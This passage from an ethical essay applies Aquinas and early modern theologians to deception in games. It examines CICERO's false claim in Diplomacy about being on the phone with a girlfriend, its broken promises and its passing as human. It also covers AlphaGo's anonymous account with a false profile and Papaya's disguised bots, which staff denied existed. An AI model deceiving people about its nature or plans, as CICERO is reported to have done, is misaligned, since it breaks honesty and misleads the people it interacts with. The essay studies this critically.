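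Skalko's argument may allow an exception for games. He writes that if anything decides whether an utterance can be an assertion, it is more reasonable to think that a society's conventions do than that the speaker's wishes do. He finds no convention that suspends assertion when murderers come to the door, but Diplomacy does have a well-known convention about false promises. A Thomist could use this point to excuse the promise of support. The phone message would still be a lie unless players had a similar convention about their private lives, and nothing in the published rules suggests one.

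Tollefsen also thinks that lying requires assertion, which is why actors on a stage are not lying. Unlike Skalko, he allows players to intend deception. In a passage that Austriaco quotes, Tollefsen argues that people who anticipate and accept bluffing are not dupes, so misleading them does not do them the injustice that a lie ordinarily does. But he does not allow false assertions even in games, so the deception must work by leading the other player from a true statement to a false conclusion.

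Tollefsen would call the phone message a lie if a person sent it as an assertion, whether or not it was table talk. If CICERO had instead written "sorry, I dropped out for ten minutes", the statement would have been true, but the player would probably still have pictured a person with a bad connection. Whether Tollefsen's view permits that reply depends on what deception the player had accepted. A player who had accepted deception only about plans could still object to being deceived about who was playing.

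Tollefsen's concern for community also explains why the phone message may seem worse than a false promise, although he would count both as lies. He thinks that telling others the truth about oneself is the most basic way people form a community. A remark about a girlfriend gives a stranger a small personal detail, and the stranger may become friendlier as well as change strategy.

Stewart Clem takes a middle position in *Lying and Truthfulness* (2023). He holds that jokes, acting and imaginative play are not lies because the speaker is not really speaking against his own mind, even though his words differ from his thoughts. Diplomacy involves some acting, since players write to one another as France or Germany. A player who writes that France has always admired the Turkish navy is playing a part.

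The phone message does not fit that part, because the supposed person at the keyboard had the girlfriend, not France. If the players had agreed to invent personalities for themselves, the girlfriend could have been part of one, and Clem's exception would apply. Without such an agreement, only one side would have been pretending, and the message would be a lie if a person had sent it, though probably a minor one. Clem considers even the lie to the Nazi officer a venial sin, regrettable but forgivable, because he thinks every available response involves some wrong.

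A defender of any of the four positions could therefore condemn the message if a human had sent it as a straightforward answer. Austriaco and Clem could excuse it in the right kind of game, but only if the other player knew what kind of game it was.

### Whether CICERO could lie

CICERO was not a human being, and Aquinas's definition of lying requires a will. He describes making a statement as an act of reason, which connects a sign with what it signifies. He thinks animals also reveal things, but by instinct and without intending to. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey that gives the leopard call when there is no leopard may send the others running, but on Aquinas's account it has not lied.

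CICERO's message had even less connection to what it described than a monkey's alarm call does. A monkey normally gives the call in response to a leopard, but nothing in CICERO's situation corresponded to a phone or a girlfriend. The model had learned the pattern of such excuses from people, some of whom were presumably telling the truth.

CICERO arguably did have goals, since its planner chose orders to improve its expected score, but those goals were only loosely connected to this sentence. One filter estimated how messages would affect the recipient's moves. Brown and colleagues set it to act in roughly 15 percent of cases, where it discarded the three worst of eight candidate messages and left the choice among the rest to chance. Even if the filter acted here, it would have favoured the phone message for being useful, not for being false. CICERO had no information about the computer failure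 to compare its answer with. A program that had a record of the failure and chose to report a phone call instead would come much closer to Aquinas's formal falsity, though people could still dispute whether it had a will.

Park and colleagues avoid this dispute by defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The definition does not require an AI system to have beliefs or desires of its own. This is useful for assessing risk, because a program can make people lose money or trust whether or not it has a mind. The definition fits CICERO's broken promises reasonably well, since they formed a pattern and helped it win.

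The definition fits the phone message less well. A single message is not systematic, and Park and colleagues admit that "systematic" is subjective. The message could count as part of a wider pattern in which CICERO wrote as a human would, but then the deception lies in the whole pattern and not especially in this message. Calling the message a "bald-faced lie" also implies a liar who knows the truth, an idea their definition was meant to avoid.

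### The responsibility of the designers

Even if CICERO was incapable of lying, its designers might have lied through it. Aquinas holds that a person can lie with any sign, including a nod, so lying does not require speech. An employer who tells his receptionist to convince callers that he is out is responsible for her false statements, even if he never learns her exact words.

Some of what the researchers did resembles the employer's instruction. They wanted CICERO to pass as human, and they noted that unnatural message timing might reveal that it was not. The message about a girlfriend served that aim, whether or not anyone had planned it.

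But the employer wants his receptionist to make a false statement, while the researchers tried to prevent such statements. They needed human messages to teach CICERO to negotiate, and those messages included personal remarks. No one on the team chose the sentence or, as far as the published accounts show, knew about it before CICERO sent it.

Only two of Aquinas's three kinds of falsity were present in this case. The program produced the false statement, and the researchers intended players to believe they were dealing with a person. But nobody willed to state that CICERO was on the phone with a girlfriend, and without that will there was no lie in Aquinas's sense. The absence of a lie does not clear the researchers of blame, just as it does not clear the man in Augustine's example who uses a true warning to send a traveller to the robbers.

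The better criticism of the researchers is that they were careless about a risk they had recognised. They knew that the model invented details about a personal life. They took their list of blocked phrases from games in which CICERO played against copies of itself, and those copies were unlikely to ask each other about a computer failure. A list of about 100 phrases was also unlikely to cover all the ways people talk about their lives. The researchers aimed only to make such messages less frequent. Their main stated reason for filtering out mistakes was that nonsense could drive away CICERO's allies, and a believable story about a phone call would not have done that.

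The designers' work on honesty had the same limitation. Vice reports that they wanted CICERO to be honest, although its training messages included lies by human players. Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player who worked on the project, told Vice that CICERO performed better when it did not lie. To find dishonest turns in the human games, the researchers estimated how likely a player was to receive a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They then removed the worst 5 percent of turns from the data for the model that matched messages to orders. This method could find broken promises, which victims notice when the orders appear, but it would rarely find a false story about a phone call, because the other player can't discover the truth.

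The team therefore had a strategic reason to make CICERO honest about its plans, but no such reason to make it honest about itself. They even had a reason not to, because they wanted it to pass as human. If they had programmed CICERO to tell curious players about a girlfriend, they would have supplied the missing will, and by Aquinas's definition they would have lied to every player who received that answer.

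The team could have reduced the risk with little effort. In a trial that lasts for weeks, computer failures are predictable, and so are players' questions about the interruptions. The team could have given CICERO a fixed reply to use after an interruption, such as "I had a technical problem and I'm back now". The player would still have thought that a person was writing until the researchers told everyone after the trial. But the reply would have been true, and the player's mistake would have come from what CICERO left out.

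## AlphaGo's sixty games under an anonymous online account

CICERO's anonymity is hard to judge by itself, because the program also sent false messages about its life. Around New Year 2017, Google's AI company DeepMind hid a program among human players without any such messages. The game was Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid to surround territory. All the stones are visible, nothing depends on chance, and the players don't need to talk, so they can hide only their plans and their identity.

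### Sixty wins in a week

DeepMind's program AlphaGo had become famous in 2016 by beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On 29 December that year, an unknown account called Magister began playing professionals on Tygem, a Korean Go server. The next day its name changed to Master, and on 1 January it moved to the Chinese server FoxGo. It won thirty games on each server. The European Go Federation's *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo* matches the names to the servers differently, but gives the same servers and total of sixty wins. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* mentions reports that one further game ended in a tie when the professional Chen Yaoye lost his connection.

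The first opponent held the lowest professional rank. By the second day the account was playing Ke Jie, then the world's number one, and it beat him twice. Players usually had 20 or 30 seconds for each move, a pace that favours computers. Nie Weiping, a veteran champion, got a minute because of his age.

AlphaGo chose the moves, and a human operator entered them and twice clicked the wrong one. After the 59th win, on 4 January, the account posted the message "I am AlphaGo's Dr Huang", according to the Taipei Times (2017). Aja Huang was a leading member of AlphaGo's development team. Gu Li, a Chinese champion who had already lost twice, then played the sixtieth game against an opponent now identified as AlphaGo.

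DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, confirmed the news the same day. He said the unofficial games were meant to check that a new prototype was working as well as the company hoped (American Go E-Journal, *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister*, 2017). This aim was narrower than Meta's, which included finding out whether CICERO could pass as human. Hassabis did not explain why the account had been anonymous. Ke Jie had reportedly learned in advance that he would be facing AlphaGo. If so, DeepMind was willing to test the program against someone who knew what it was.

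### What the opponents suspected

The first day's opponents had little evidence of who they were playing. A made-up name did not show that a player was an AI, because human professionals used them too. In *Who's playing in Tygem?*, posted on a Go forum, xiayun and pookpooi (2017) matched names such as "black2012" to well-known players.

The winning streak and the speed of play soon led people to suspect a machine. Yu Bin, the head coach of China's national team, said that no human could make a move almost every five seconds, according to the Taipei Times. NextShark's *Mysterious ‘Go’ Master Who’s Been Destroying World’s Top Players* quotes a 31 December post in which Ke Jie brought up Go software. When the account reached fifty wins, the American Go E-Journal described an almost universal consensus that it was an AI, though people were still arguing about whether it was AlphaGo. Huang responded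 to that theory with one word, "interesting".

Professionals kept playing anyway. Chou Chun-hsun, who lost on the last day, said he had recognised that the moves were not human, had enjoyed losing and hoped to play again. Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, to any human who could beat the account. Fortune (2017) quotes a bleaker post of Gu's, in which he wrote that AlphaGo had overturned the judgment of Go players. It also quotes another player's memory of a shocked Ke Jie repeating "it's too strong".

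These players were upset about what the games implied for human Go, and none of these reports quotes anyone complaining about the secrecy. But journalists quoted famous players, whose losses mostly came after suspicion had spread that the account was an AI. Nobody seems to have asked the lesser-known professionals who played on the first day, when there was the best reason to assume the opponent was a person.

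### Ambushes and hidden plans

Aquinas asks in the *Summa* (*Question 40. War*) whether soldiers may use ambushes. He accepts that an ambush is meant to deceive, and he answers that soldiers may hide their plans from an enemy but may not lie or break promises to him. He forbids lies and broken promises because even enemies have agreements to honour, and permits hidden plans because nobody has to reveal everything. An objector argues that ambushes break the golden rule, since no one wants to walk into one. Aquinas replies that a person who wanted others to hide nothing from him would have a disordered will.

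Go depends on hidden plans. A player may threaten one corner to prepare an attack on another, and an opponent who insisted on being told the plan would not really want to play Go. If soldiers may hide their plans when lives are at stake, players may certainly hide theirs in an unofficial game.

Aquinas's passage on ambushes is less helpful on the question of identity. Soldiers who walk into an ambush don't know where the enemy is, but they know that they are at war and with whom. People also owe less candour to an enemy than to someone who has accepted an invitation to play. Aquinas shows that silence about oneself need not be a lie, but he doesn't settle what one player owes another.

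Following Augustine, Aquinas defends ambushes by citing God's command that Joshua set one at the city of Ai. In the Book of Joshua, the main Israelite force pretends to run away so that the defenders will chase it and leave the city open. Aquinas does not mention the pretended flight here. It seems to go beyond hiding a plan, because it gave the defenders a false belief. Whether it was a kind of lie depends on when a deed counts as a statement.

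### Whether an account can be a false sign

Aquinas holds that people can lie with gestures, even a nod, as well as with words. In *Question 111. Dissimulation and hypocrisy*, from New Advent's online edition of the *Summa*, he applies this to how people present themselves. Truthfulness requires them to show themselves outwardly as they are, so dissimulation, which means signifying by deeds that they are something they are not, is a lie and always a sin. But he makes the same exception for silence as he does for war, so people do not dissemble if they simply don't show what they are.

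He illustrates this with religious dress. People already agree that a monk's habit signifies that its wearer has taken on a demanding way of life, so the habit can be used to lie. A man is a hypocrite if he puts it on to look holy, but not if he puts it on sincerely and then falls short, because he has no duty to announce his sins by taking it off.

Whether an account on a Go server implies a human player therefore depends on what people there take accounts to mean. Strong programs were publicly known by the end of 2016. In a forum post, pookpooi listed six, including Master, that were thought to play at professional level. If players knew they might face such programs, an account implied only that somebody wanted a game. If a rule had required programs to carry a label, an account without one would have implied a person.

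Playing Go well did not amount to a claim to be human, although the professionals reasonably assumed on the first day that their opponent was a person, and DeepMind benefited from that assumption. A critic could object that strong play was itself a sign, since until AlphaGo only people could beat a leading professional, and anyone who did so was presumably human. But strong play was evidence about the player, not a sign the player gave. In the same way, a stranger's fluent French may lead people to think he grew up in France, but he has not told them so by speaking it well.

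The account's profile is harder to defend. The Taipei Times, citing the Chinese outlet The Observer, reports that Master first registered as a South Korean player. The newspaper interpreted this as a homage to the South Korean Go academy, which had awarded AlphaGo the top professional rank, ninth dan, after the match with Lee Sedol. If someone at DeepMind chose the nationality deliberately, that person made a false statement. The homage would not excuse it, because opponents could not have recognised it.

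The false South Korean nationality on Master's profile apparently misled at least one person about where the program came from. The forum member pookpooi already took Master for a program and could think of only one South Korean program that it might be. An opponent on the first day would more naturally have pictured a Korean professional.

Both account names also carried the suffix "(P)". On OGS, a different server, a "p" marks known professionals, according to the forum thread *What do d,k, and p mean on OGS?* If it meant the same on Tygem and FoxGo, DeepMind could have cited the Korean certificate in its defence, but the opponents would still have taken the letter to mean a human professional.

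### When a seller has to speak

Silence can be unjust even without a false sign. In *Of Cheating, Which Is Committed In Buying And Selling*, Aquinas asks whether sellers must reveal the faults in their goods. He starts from the principle that it is always wrong to give people an occasion of loss or danger, although one need not always give them helpful advice. A seller who stays silent about a hidden fault causes a loss if he charges the full price, or danger if the fault makes the goods unsafe, as with a tottering house sold as a safe one. In either case he owes the buyer compensation. If he asks a fair price for a one-eyed horse, he need not point out the missing eye, because the buyer can see it.

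Aquinas contrasts this with a merchant who brings wheat to a place where it is expensive and knows that others are bringing more. The buyers would offer less if they knew this too. Aquinas thinks it would be very virtuous to tell them, but justice does not require it. A fault makes goods worth less than they seem at the time of sale, whereas the wheat is still worth the current price when the merchant sells it.

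The case was old and disputed. Decock and Hallebeek (2010), in *Pre-contractual duties to inform in Early Modern Scholasticism*, trace it to Cicero, the Roman statesman, whose merchant arrives in starving Rhodes ahead of other grain ships. Cicero thought the merchant should tell buyers that the other ships were coming, as did Ambrose, the fourth-century bishop of Milan. Konrad Summenhart, a late fifteenth-century theologian at Tübingen, argued that grain on its way already affects what wheat is worth, and that a buyer who doesn't know about it consents by mistake. His colleague Gabriel Biel agreed with Aquinas that the merchant could stay silent, because the future is uncertain and the other ships might never arrive. Some later theologians compared business to a game of chance, in which merchants are allowed to profit from knowing more because they could still be wrong.

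The wheat merchant's excuse covers what DeepMind knew about AlphaGo's strength. The company expected its prototype to win, but it was playing the games to find out, much as the merchant was betting on when the other ships would come in. But DeepMind knew that its player was a machine. The excuse does not apply to that, because it was a present fact about the opponent DeepMind was offering, as lameness is a fact about a horse.

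A hidden fault is the closer comparison, and Biel's treatment of faults gives a useful test. According to Decock and Hallebeek, Biel held that a seller may keep quiet about a fault if the buyer would still have bought at a lower price and the seller charges that price, but not if the buyer would have refused altogether. Summenhart thought that in the second case the buyer had not consented at all and should get all his money back.

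Nobody paid to play Master, and its opponents lost only a short game and the effort they put into it. Most would probably have accepted this. Professionals kept playing after nearly everyone had concluded that Master was an AI, and Gu Li came back for a third game after Huang had identified it. Master's opponents got to play the strongest player they had ever met, and the Go world got sixty game records to study. The British player Niall Cardin told Scientific American that having so many new and surprising moves to look at was "fantastic".

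Summenhart held that an obvious fault still counts as hidden if the seller suspects that this particular buyer has missed it. By that standard, even if the winning streak made the machine as obvious as a missing eye, DeepMind could not have relied on that for every opponent. An opponent who had not followed the news would have been in that buyer's position, as was everyone who played before there was any news.

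### Who has a right to know

Modern Catholic teaching also limits the listener's right to the truth. According to the Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, nobody has to reveal the truth to a person who has no right to know it, and other people's good and safety, respect for privacy, and the common good are sufficient reasons for staying silent or using "discreet language". Huang's "interesting" was discreet in this sense because it avoided the question without stating anything false, whereas a "no" would have been a lie.

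None of these reasons clearly applies to a company that wants to test a product. DeepMind could appeal to privacy, since firms often keep unfinished work to themselves. That is a good reason not to tell a curious spectator, but a weaker reason not to tell an opponent, whose time and effort went into the test. An opponent who asked whether he was playing a program would have had a strong claim to a straight answer.

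The USCCB's edition of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* recommends the golden rule as a guide to whether one should reveal the truth. For AlphaGo's anonymous games, the rule gives a mixed result. A professional who plays under a pseudonym can hardly object when his opponent does the same, but he might well object to taking part in a company's test without knowing it. DeepMind's engineers would probably object too if another firm tested a product on them without telling them.

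### Real gold and counterfeit gold

The most serious charge against DeepMind is that a person entered moves chosen by a program without telling the opponents. If an ordinary player did this, others would call it cheating, even if he had never claimed that the moves were his own. Players assume that their opponents choose their own moves.

DeepMind can reply that a cheat hides the use of an AI to keep something he has not earned, such as a prize or a reputation. Nobody won a prize with the Master account, and within a week DeepMind had given the credit to AlphaGo. This defends DeepMind against the charge of theft, but not against the complaint that it misled some players about what sort of contest they were in.

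Aquinas's remarks on alchemy, in the same question, *Of Cheating, Which Is Committed In Buying And Selling*, offer a better defence. An objector suggests that artificial gold is fine to sell because it makes equally good cups. Aquinas answers that the alchemists' product is a fraud because it lacks the nature of gold and some of its effects, but that if alchemists ever made real gold, they could lawfully sell it as genuine. On this view, a thing's origin doesn't matter so long as it really is what the buyer is paying for.

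Professionals who played fast games against strangers with made-up names were mostly looking for good Go. AlphaGo gave them that, and its moves were no less real for having come from a machine. But the same account would have been a fake to someone who wanted a human rival or a measure of his standing among people. The hidden-fault rule covers both kinds of player because it depends on how much ignorance harms the particular person. It harmed most of Master's opponents very little. If they had each staked money on the result, the machine's hidden strength would have caused the kind of loss that Aquinas required sellers to prevent.

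DeepMind could also have avoided the problem by identifying the player in the profile as a program instead of a South Korean. This would hardly have weakened its test, because opponents in Go cannot gang up on a machine as they can in Diplomacy, and professionals were evidently willing to play one.

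## Papaya's bots in cash tournaments and the ethics of the gaming contract

Customers of Papaya Gaming, an Israeli company that makes mobile games such as Solitaire Cash and Bubble Cash, paid to enter tournaments for cash prizes, whereas nobody lost money to CICERO or to AlphaGo's anonymous account. From 2019 until late 2023, many of the customers' opponents were bots that Papaya had entered and that appeared to be other customers. A rival, Skillz, sued Papaya in New York in 2024. In 2026 a jury awarded Skillz $420 million, and the judge then replaced that sum with $719 million of Papaya's profits.

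The lawsuit was about advertising. Catholic theologians of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries worked out detailed answers to the older question of whether a winner may keep money won by hiding an advantage.

### How the tournaments worked

In a Papaya tournament, each customer plays alone and gets a score, and the players with the highest scores win prizes. Papaya promised to match customers with others of similar skill. It called its games "fair" and "skill-based" and said it had no vested interest in who won. Its video advertisements showed people playing the games.

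A new company in this market has trouble finding enough customers of similar skill who want to play at the same time. Skillz, which opened the first such platform in 2012, spent heavily to build its customer base, while Papaya used bots. Federal judge Denise Cote's opinion sending the case to trial, *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd* (Cote, 2025), describes two kinds. Liquidity bots filled empty places so that a tournament would finish quickly and the winners could spend their prizes on another one. With tailored bots, Papaya fixed the result by deciding where a customer should finish, giving every other place in the tournament to a bot, and setting the bots' scores accordingly. It could, for example, let someone on a losing streak win to keep them playing.

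The bots did not play solitaire. *False advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award* (Tushnet, 2026) quotes Cote's later finding that they were essentially scores chosen by algorithms and "not artificially intelligent players". Papaya deliberately gave them usernames and profiles so that they would look like customers, whereas CICERO's claim to have a girlfriend was not a deliberate choice by its developers.

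Skillz said in a statement, reported in GamesBeat's *Skillz (now Firy) wins $719M judgment against Papaya Gaming*, that more than 13 million bots outnumbered about 11 million human players between 2021 and 2024, and that Papaya never paid customers roughly $4.7 billion of the $6.7 billion in prizes it had advertised. Cote repeated these numbers in July 2026, but she was reading the trial evidence in the light most favourable to Skillz, as judges must when the losing side challenges a verdict. Read that way, the evidence also showed that tailored bots played in over 630 million tournaments, about a quarter of the total, and that more than half of the human players had entered at least one tournament in which such bots were there to make them lose.

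The $4.7 billion is not the amount that players lost. Suppose one person and nineteen bots enter a tournament with a $10 entry fee and a single prize of $200. If a bot wins, the advertised $200 goes unpaid, but the person has lost only $10, because the bots' entry fees were fictitious too.

### What Papaya told players who asked

Some suspicious customers asked Papaya whether their opponents were real. In response to such questions, Papaya denied using bots more than 200 times between 2021 and 2023. When one player asked whether opponents were ever computers, Papaya said no and added that controlling tournaments would be unfair to other players. Executives chose to tell another customer that the platform had "real players", and blamed rare cases of players using automated systems.

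Papaya also deleted Facebook posts that mentioned bots. It closed the accounts of two players who had voiced suspicions, and its chief technology officer said one of them "smells like trouble". As more customers noticed the bots, executives had the bots changed to seem more human. One employee recommended that the bots win by smaller margins, which would be less obvious.

Papaya's representative in the lawsuit called the denials an unfortunate mistake by an outside customer service firm. If the people who wrote the replies believed them, they did not lie in Aquinas's sense. Anyone at Papaya who knew about the bots and wanted customers to receive that answer would still be responsible for it. Cote noted that the executives themselves had invoked their constitutional right to remain silent rather than call the denials a mistake. After the trial she concluded that they had directed the denials.

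Papaya's denials make its case much worse than AlphaGo's, where Aja Huang only dodged the question. A customer who asked Papaya about bots was trying to find out what kind of contest it ran before paying to enter another, and Papaya gave a false answer. Whatever the customer may have tacitly accepted before asking, they then agreed to keep playing on the basis of what Papaya had told them.

### Papaya's defences

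Skillz sued Papaya under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies sue competitors over false advertising, and under a New York law against deceptive business practices. Papaya argued that its advertisements never said there were no bots. Cote replied that the test was how a reasonable customer would understand the advertisements, and that a jury could find that "players" and "individuals" over the age of 18 had to mean people. According to the law firm DWO's summary, *Skillz v. Papaya*, Papaya also argued that the Lanham Act imposes no general duty to disclose bots. Cote answered that Skillz's case did not rest on silence alone, because Papaya had made false statements.

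An expert for Papaya concluded that skill still affected its tournaments more than chance did. That may have been true on average, but a customer in a tournament with tailored bots could lose however well they played. Papaya also defended its claim to have no vested interest by pointing out that bots paid no entry fees, so it earned less from tournaments that included them. Its experts added that human players had received more prize money in total because of the bots. Cote left the jury to decide whether Papaya's claim was false in context.

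Papaya came closest to an argument from consent when it claimed that bots are so common in the industry that customers "fully expect" them. On the expectations reading, that would matter a great deal if it were true. But when customers asked about bots, Papaya denied there were any, more than 200 times. The rules reading, which favoured CICERO's researchers, doesn't help Papaya either. According to Skillz's complaint, as summarised in Perkins Coie's *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming*, rules for the contests prohibited robotic or pre-programmed methods of entry.

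On 23 April 2026 the jury found for Skillz and awarded $420 million, which Perkins Coie describes as the largest damages award in the history of the Lanham Act. In July Cote ordered Papaya to give up $719 million in profits and pay about $10.1 million towards Skillz's legal fees. The $719 million is an alternative to the jury's award, so Skillz cannot collect both, as Regulatory Oversight's *When Skill-Based Isn't* (2026) explains. Papaya announced it would appeal, according to CTech's *Papaya ordered to pay $719 million in Skillz dispute*.

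Skillz's damages expert arrived at the $719 million by comparing what the two companies spent to gain each paying user. He calculated that Skillz had spent 2.1 times as much as Papaya at a similar stage of growth. He divided Papaya's yearly growth rates by 2.1 to estimate how it would have grown without bots, and then worked out the difference in profit. Papaya objected that its cheaper growth might be partly due to better design or marketing. The figure is an estimate of Papaya's gain, so even if it is right, it doesn't measure how much any player lost.

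The case concerned false advertising and not bots as such, so Cote did not have to decide what the players had consented to, and she refused to ban Papaya from using bots. Her judgment would pose no risk to a company that labelled its bots honestly.

One of Cote's rulings on damages also bears on consent. Papaya wanted the jury to compare what had happened with a world in which it used the same bots but disclosed them. Cote held that no such world could have existed, because payment companies would have refused to work with Papaya and customers would not have wanted to play against bots. If she is right, the bots were like a defect that would stop a buyer from purchasing the goods.

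### How many players would have refused

Skillz's best-known evidence on this point is a survey by the economist Andreas Groehn, who asked 500 people how they would react if they learned that some opponents they had thought were human in cash games were bots. Among those asked about stopping, 66.8 percent said they would be likely or very likely to stop playing. Among those asked about continuing, 51.2 percent said they would be unlikely or very unlikely to continue.

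For comparison, he asked the same people how they would react to waiting an hour for a game's result. On the first wording, 54.8 percent said they would probably stop, and on the second, 40.8 percent said they would probably not continue. Bots therefore put off more people than the delay did, by about 12 percentage points on the first wording and 10 on the second. Summaries that mention only the 66.8 percent, as DWO's does, make dislike of bots look stronger than the survey showed.

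Papaya objected that Groehn had measured how people feel about being deceived, not about bots. The objection has some merit, because his question described people who had believed their opponents were human. Some of those who said they would stop might have joined a tournament with openly labelled bots. On the acceptance reading, they would then have consented to playing against bots but not to being lied to about them.

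In an earlier survey, Groehn showed Papaya's marketing to 400 people who had played such games. After watching a video advertisement, 45.8 percent thought that all the players were human. That rose to 60 percent after they read a description composed of Papaya's statements. A customer who is unsure about bots has not agreed to play them, so Papaya could not establish consent just by saying that many customers never assumed everyone was human. Its assurances also seem to have made people less likely to suspect bots.

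### The gaming contract

Medieval preachers often called dice an invention of the devil. From about 1580, Catholic theologians increasingly treated gambling as a contract and discussed it alongside rents and business partnerships. In *Alea iacta non est*, a study of their writing on games of chance, Sosa Mayor (2023) links the change to the growing importance of confession. Priests had to tell penitents whether they could keep their winnings, and could not do so with a general warning about greed.

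Martino Bonacina, one of these theologians, defined the gaming contract as an agreement in which each player risks something in the hope of gaining what the other has risked. On this view, a fair loss is not an injustice. The Dominican Francisco Guijarro explained that players buy the hope of winning by accepting the danger of losing. The winner may keep the stake, provided the contract was just.

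Consent had to be free. Bonacina required that nobody draw another person into a game by force, insults or deception. The Jesuit Pedro de Calatayud held that even slight fear voids a contract in conscience and obliges the winner to return the money, although a court would act only if the fear was grave. Confessors had to judge threats such as "I won't pay you unless you keep playing".

The players also had to be entitled to give away what they staked. In early modern law, many people under 25, married women and members of the clergy could not freely dispose of property. Anyone who won such property from them normally had to return it, even if they had won it honestly.

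The third condition was equality. According to the Dominican Francisco García, players had to share the chances of winning and losing evenly, and no player could have a great advantage that the others didn't know about. A player with such an advantage, such as better information about the subject of a bet, had to reveal it or return the winnings. If the other player then accepted the odds, almost all the authors saw nothing wrong, citing the Roman maxim that no wrong is done to someone who consents.

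Finally, the game had to be free of fraud. Theologians wrote at length about marked cards, mirrors and accomplices, and all of them seem to have required cheats to return what they had won. The Jesuit Fernando Rebello condemned any fraud against justice or the rules of the game, but held that tricks the game allows, such as pretending to be afraid, were not sinful and created no duty to repay. Theologians usually reasoned that every player knew the common tricks and many used them, so the tricks gave nobody an unfair advantage.

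This comes close to the expectations reading of consent. Bonacina even defined the rules of a game as those that people observe where they are playing. It is also more lenient than Aquinas's rule against dissimulation, which a player seems to break by feigning fear over a strong hand.

Papaya's tailored bots fail the tests of equality and fraud. Its customers did not have an even chance of winning when the company had already chosen the result, and no custom of the game allowed this. The theologians Sosa Mayor discusses were writing about games of chance. Equality is harder to define in games of skill, where the better player is supposed to win, but Papaya defined it for its own games by promising opponents of similar skill.

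The equality condition also applies to contests between people. Skillz, like Papaya, promised matches between players of equal skill, but it did not dispute that it allowed wider gaps in skill the longer a player waited. It also used what it called a "Determined Outcome Matcher" when a user's win rate fell outside a certain range. Papaya brought counterclaims over these practices, and Cote dismissed them in another *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd* opinion (November 2025) because Papaya had not shown that the practices injured it. She did not decide whether Skillz's promises were false. Under García's rule, a company that promises an even match and knowingly arranges a very uneven one wrongs the weaker player.

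### The expert who pretends to be a beginner

Bonacina raised two questions about skilled players that resemble the problem of undisclosed bots. He asked whether someone sins by pretending to know less about a game to draw others into it, and whether a player who is sure of being far more skilful may keep the winnings.

The argument for leniency follows Rebello. Pretending to be a beginner looks much like pretending to be afraid, since in both cases a player puts on an act and the opponent has to judge it. If the regulars at a table all fumble with their chips to look inexperienced, the act is part of the game there, and a newcomer should be as wary of it as of any other bluff.

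The first argument against feigning inexperience is that it is meant to draw the other person into the game, whereas feigning fear is meant to influence a bet in a game both players have already joined. Bonacina's ban on luring people into a game by deception seems to forbid feigning inexperience. García's rule also counts against experts who do this, because it requires them to reveal a great advantage.

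The size of the advantage partly reconciles the two arguments. Equality never required opponents to be identical, so a player who is slightly better than he looks wins little more than he would in a fair game. A professional who poses as a novice among real novices takes their money almost at will, and on García's view he has to give it back. Custom protects him only against players who know that the regulars all fumble on purpose, and a tourist who sits down with them does not know this.

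Papaya tailored wins for discouraged customers so that they would pay to enter again, believing they had earned the victory. Pool hustlers often do something similar, losing a few low-stakes games so that the victim will think the match is winnable and raise the stakes. Papaya misled these customers about their own skill as well as about their opponents.

### What a hidden advantage costs

Suppose two players stake 10 each and the winner takes both stakes. If a player wins with probability p, the average result per game is

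E = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

In an even match p is 0.5, so E is zero and neither player expects to gain or lose over many games. If the opponent is secretly an expert or a machine that wins 65 percent of the time, p is 0.35 and E is −3. The weaker player still wins about one game in three, but loses 3 per game on average, or about 300 over a hundred games.

The player would find this hard to notice. Someone who plays ten games against this opponent has about a 51 percent chance of winning three or fewer. In an even match the chance is still about 17 percent, so a bad result in one evening is weak evidence of a mismatch. This is a practical reason for García's rule that the stronger player has to reveal a great advantage, because the weaker one may find out only after losing a lot of money.

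Players can lose large sums before they suspect that they are playing against bots. Bloomberg Law's *Gamers Say They're Losing Thousands to Bots in Cash Tournaments* (2024) describes a woman in Washington state who lost $22,000 over 16 months in solitaire tournaments run by another company, AviaGames. She kept playing because she thought she would eventually win it back, and only later learned that her opponents may have been bots.

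The average result does not capture every kind of unfairness. If a company fixed every game so that a customer won exactly half of them, the customer's average loss would be zero, as in an even match, but nothing the customer did would make any difference. For the same reason, the total prize money Papaya paid to humans could not show that its games were fair. A customer who played well and lost to a score Papaya had invented was cheated, even if another customer received an undeserved prize.

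Modern Catholic teaching largely keeps the older doctrine. Under paragraph 2413 of the Catechism of the Catholic Church, games of chance and wagers are not in themselves unjust, but unfair wagers and cheating at games are grave matter unless the damage is so slight that the person who suffers it could not reasonably consider it significant. An average loss of $3 in a single game may well be slight, but a loss of $22,000 is not. The exception is harder to apply to a company that plans a very large gain by taking a little from each of several million people. It would be strange to excuse the whole plan because the losses were spread across so many victims.

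### What restitution would require

For the theologians, restitution meant giving people back what belonged to them or making good their loss. The duty bound the cheat in conscience, whether or not a court enforced it. The Franciscan Enrique de Villalobos explained that cheats owed restitution because the money had changed hands unjustly. The loser had accepted the terms of the game, which excluded lies and deceit.

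The amount to repay depends on how the deception affected each player's consent. Suppose a hundred people each play one game for stakes of 10 against the hidden expert, who wins 65 percent of the time. On average, 65 of them lose 10 and 35 win 10, so he makes a profit of 300. If they would have played him anyway at fair odds, he could repay each player 3, the value of his hidden advantage, or 300 in all.

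If his opponents would have refused to play him at all, he owes the 65 losers their whole stakes, a total of 650. He can hardly reduce this by demanding his own stakes back from the 35 winners, because he knew what he was risking, and no wrong is done to the willing. This follows the distinction that Gabriel Biel drew for sellers with faulty goods. A cheat who makes restitution may therefore have to repay more than twice his profit.

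In Papaya's case, most of the money would go to Skillz, which has its own claim because the false advertising drew customers away from it. But paying Skillz does not return anything to the people who entered the tournaments. Players brought a separate class action in California, which Papaya agreed to settle while denying wrongdoing. The Superior Court of California, Los Angeles County's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* describes a $15 million fund for people in the United States who had deposited money in Papaya's games between January 2019 and September 2024. Up to a third of it could go to the lawyers, and administration would cost about $390,000.

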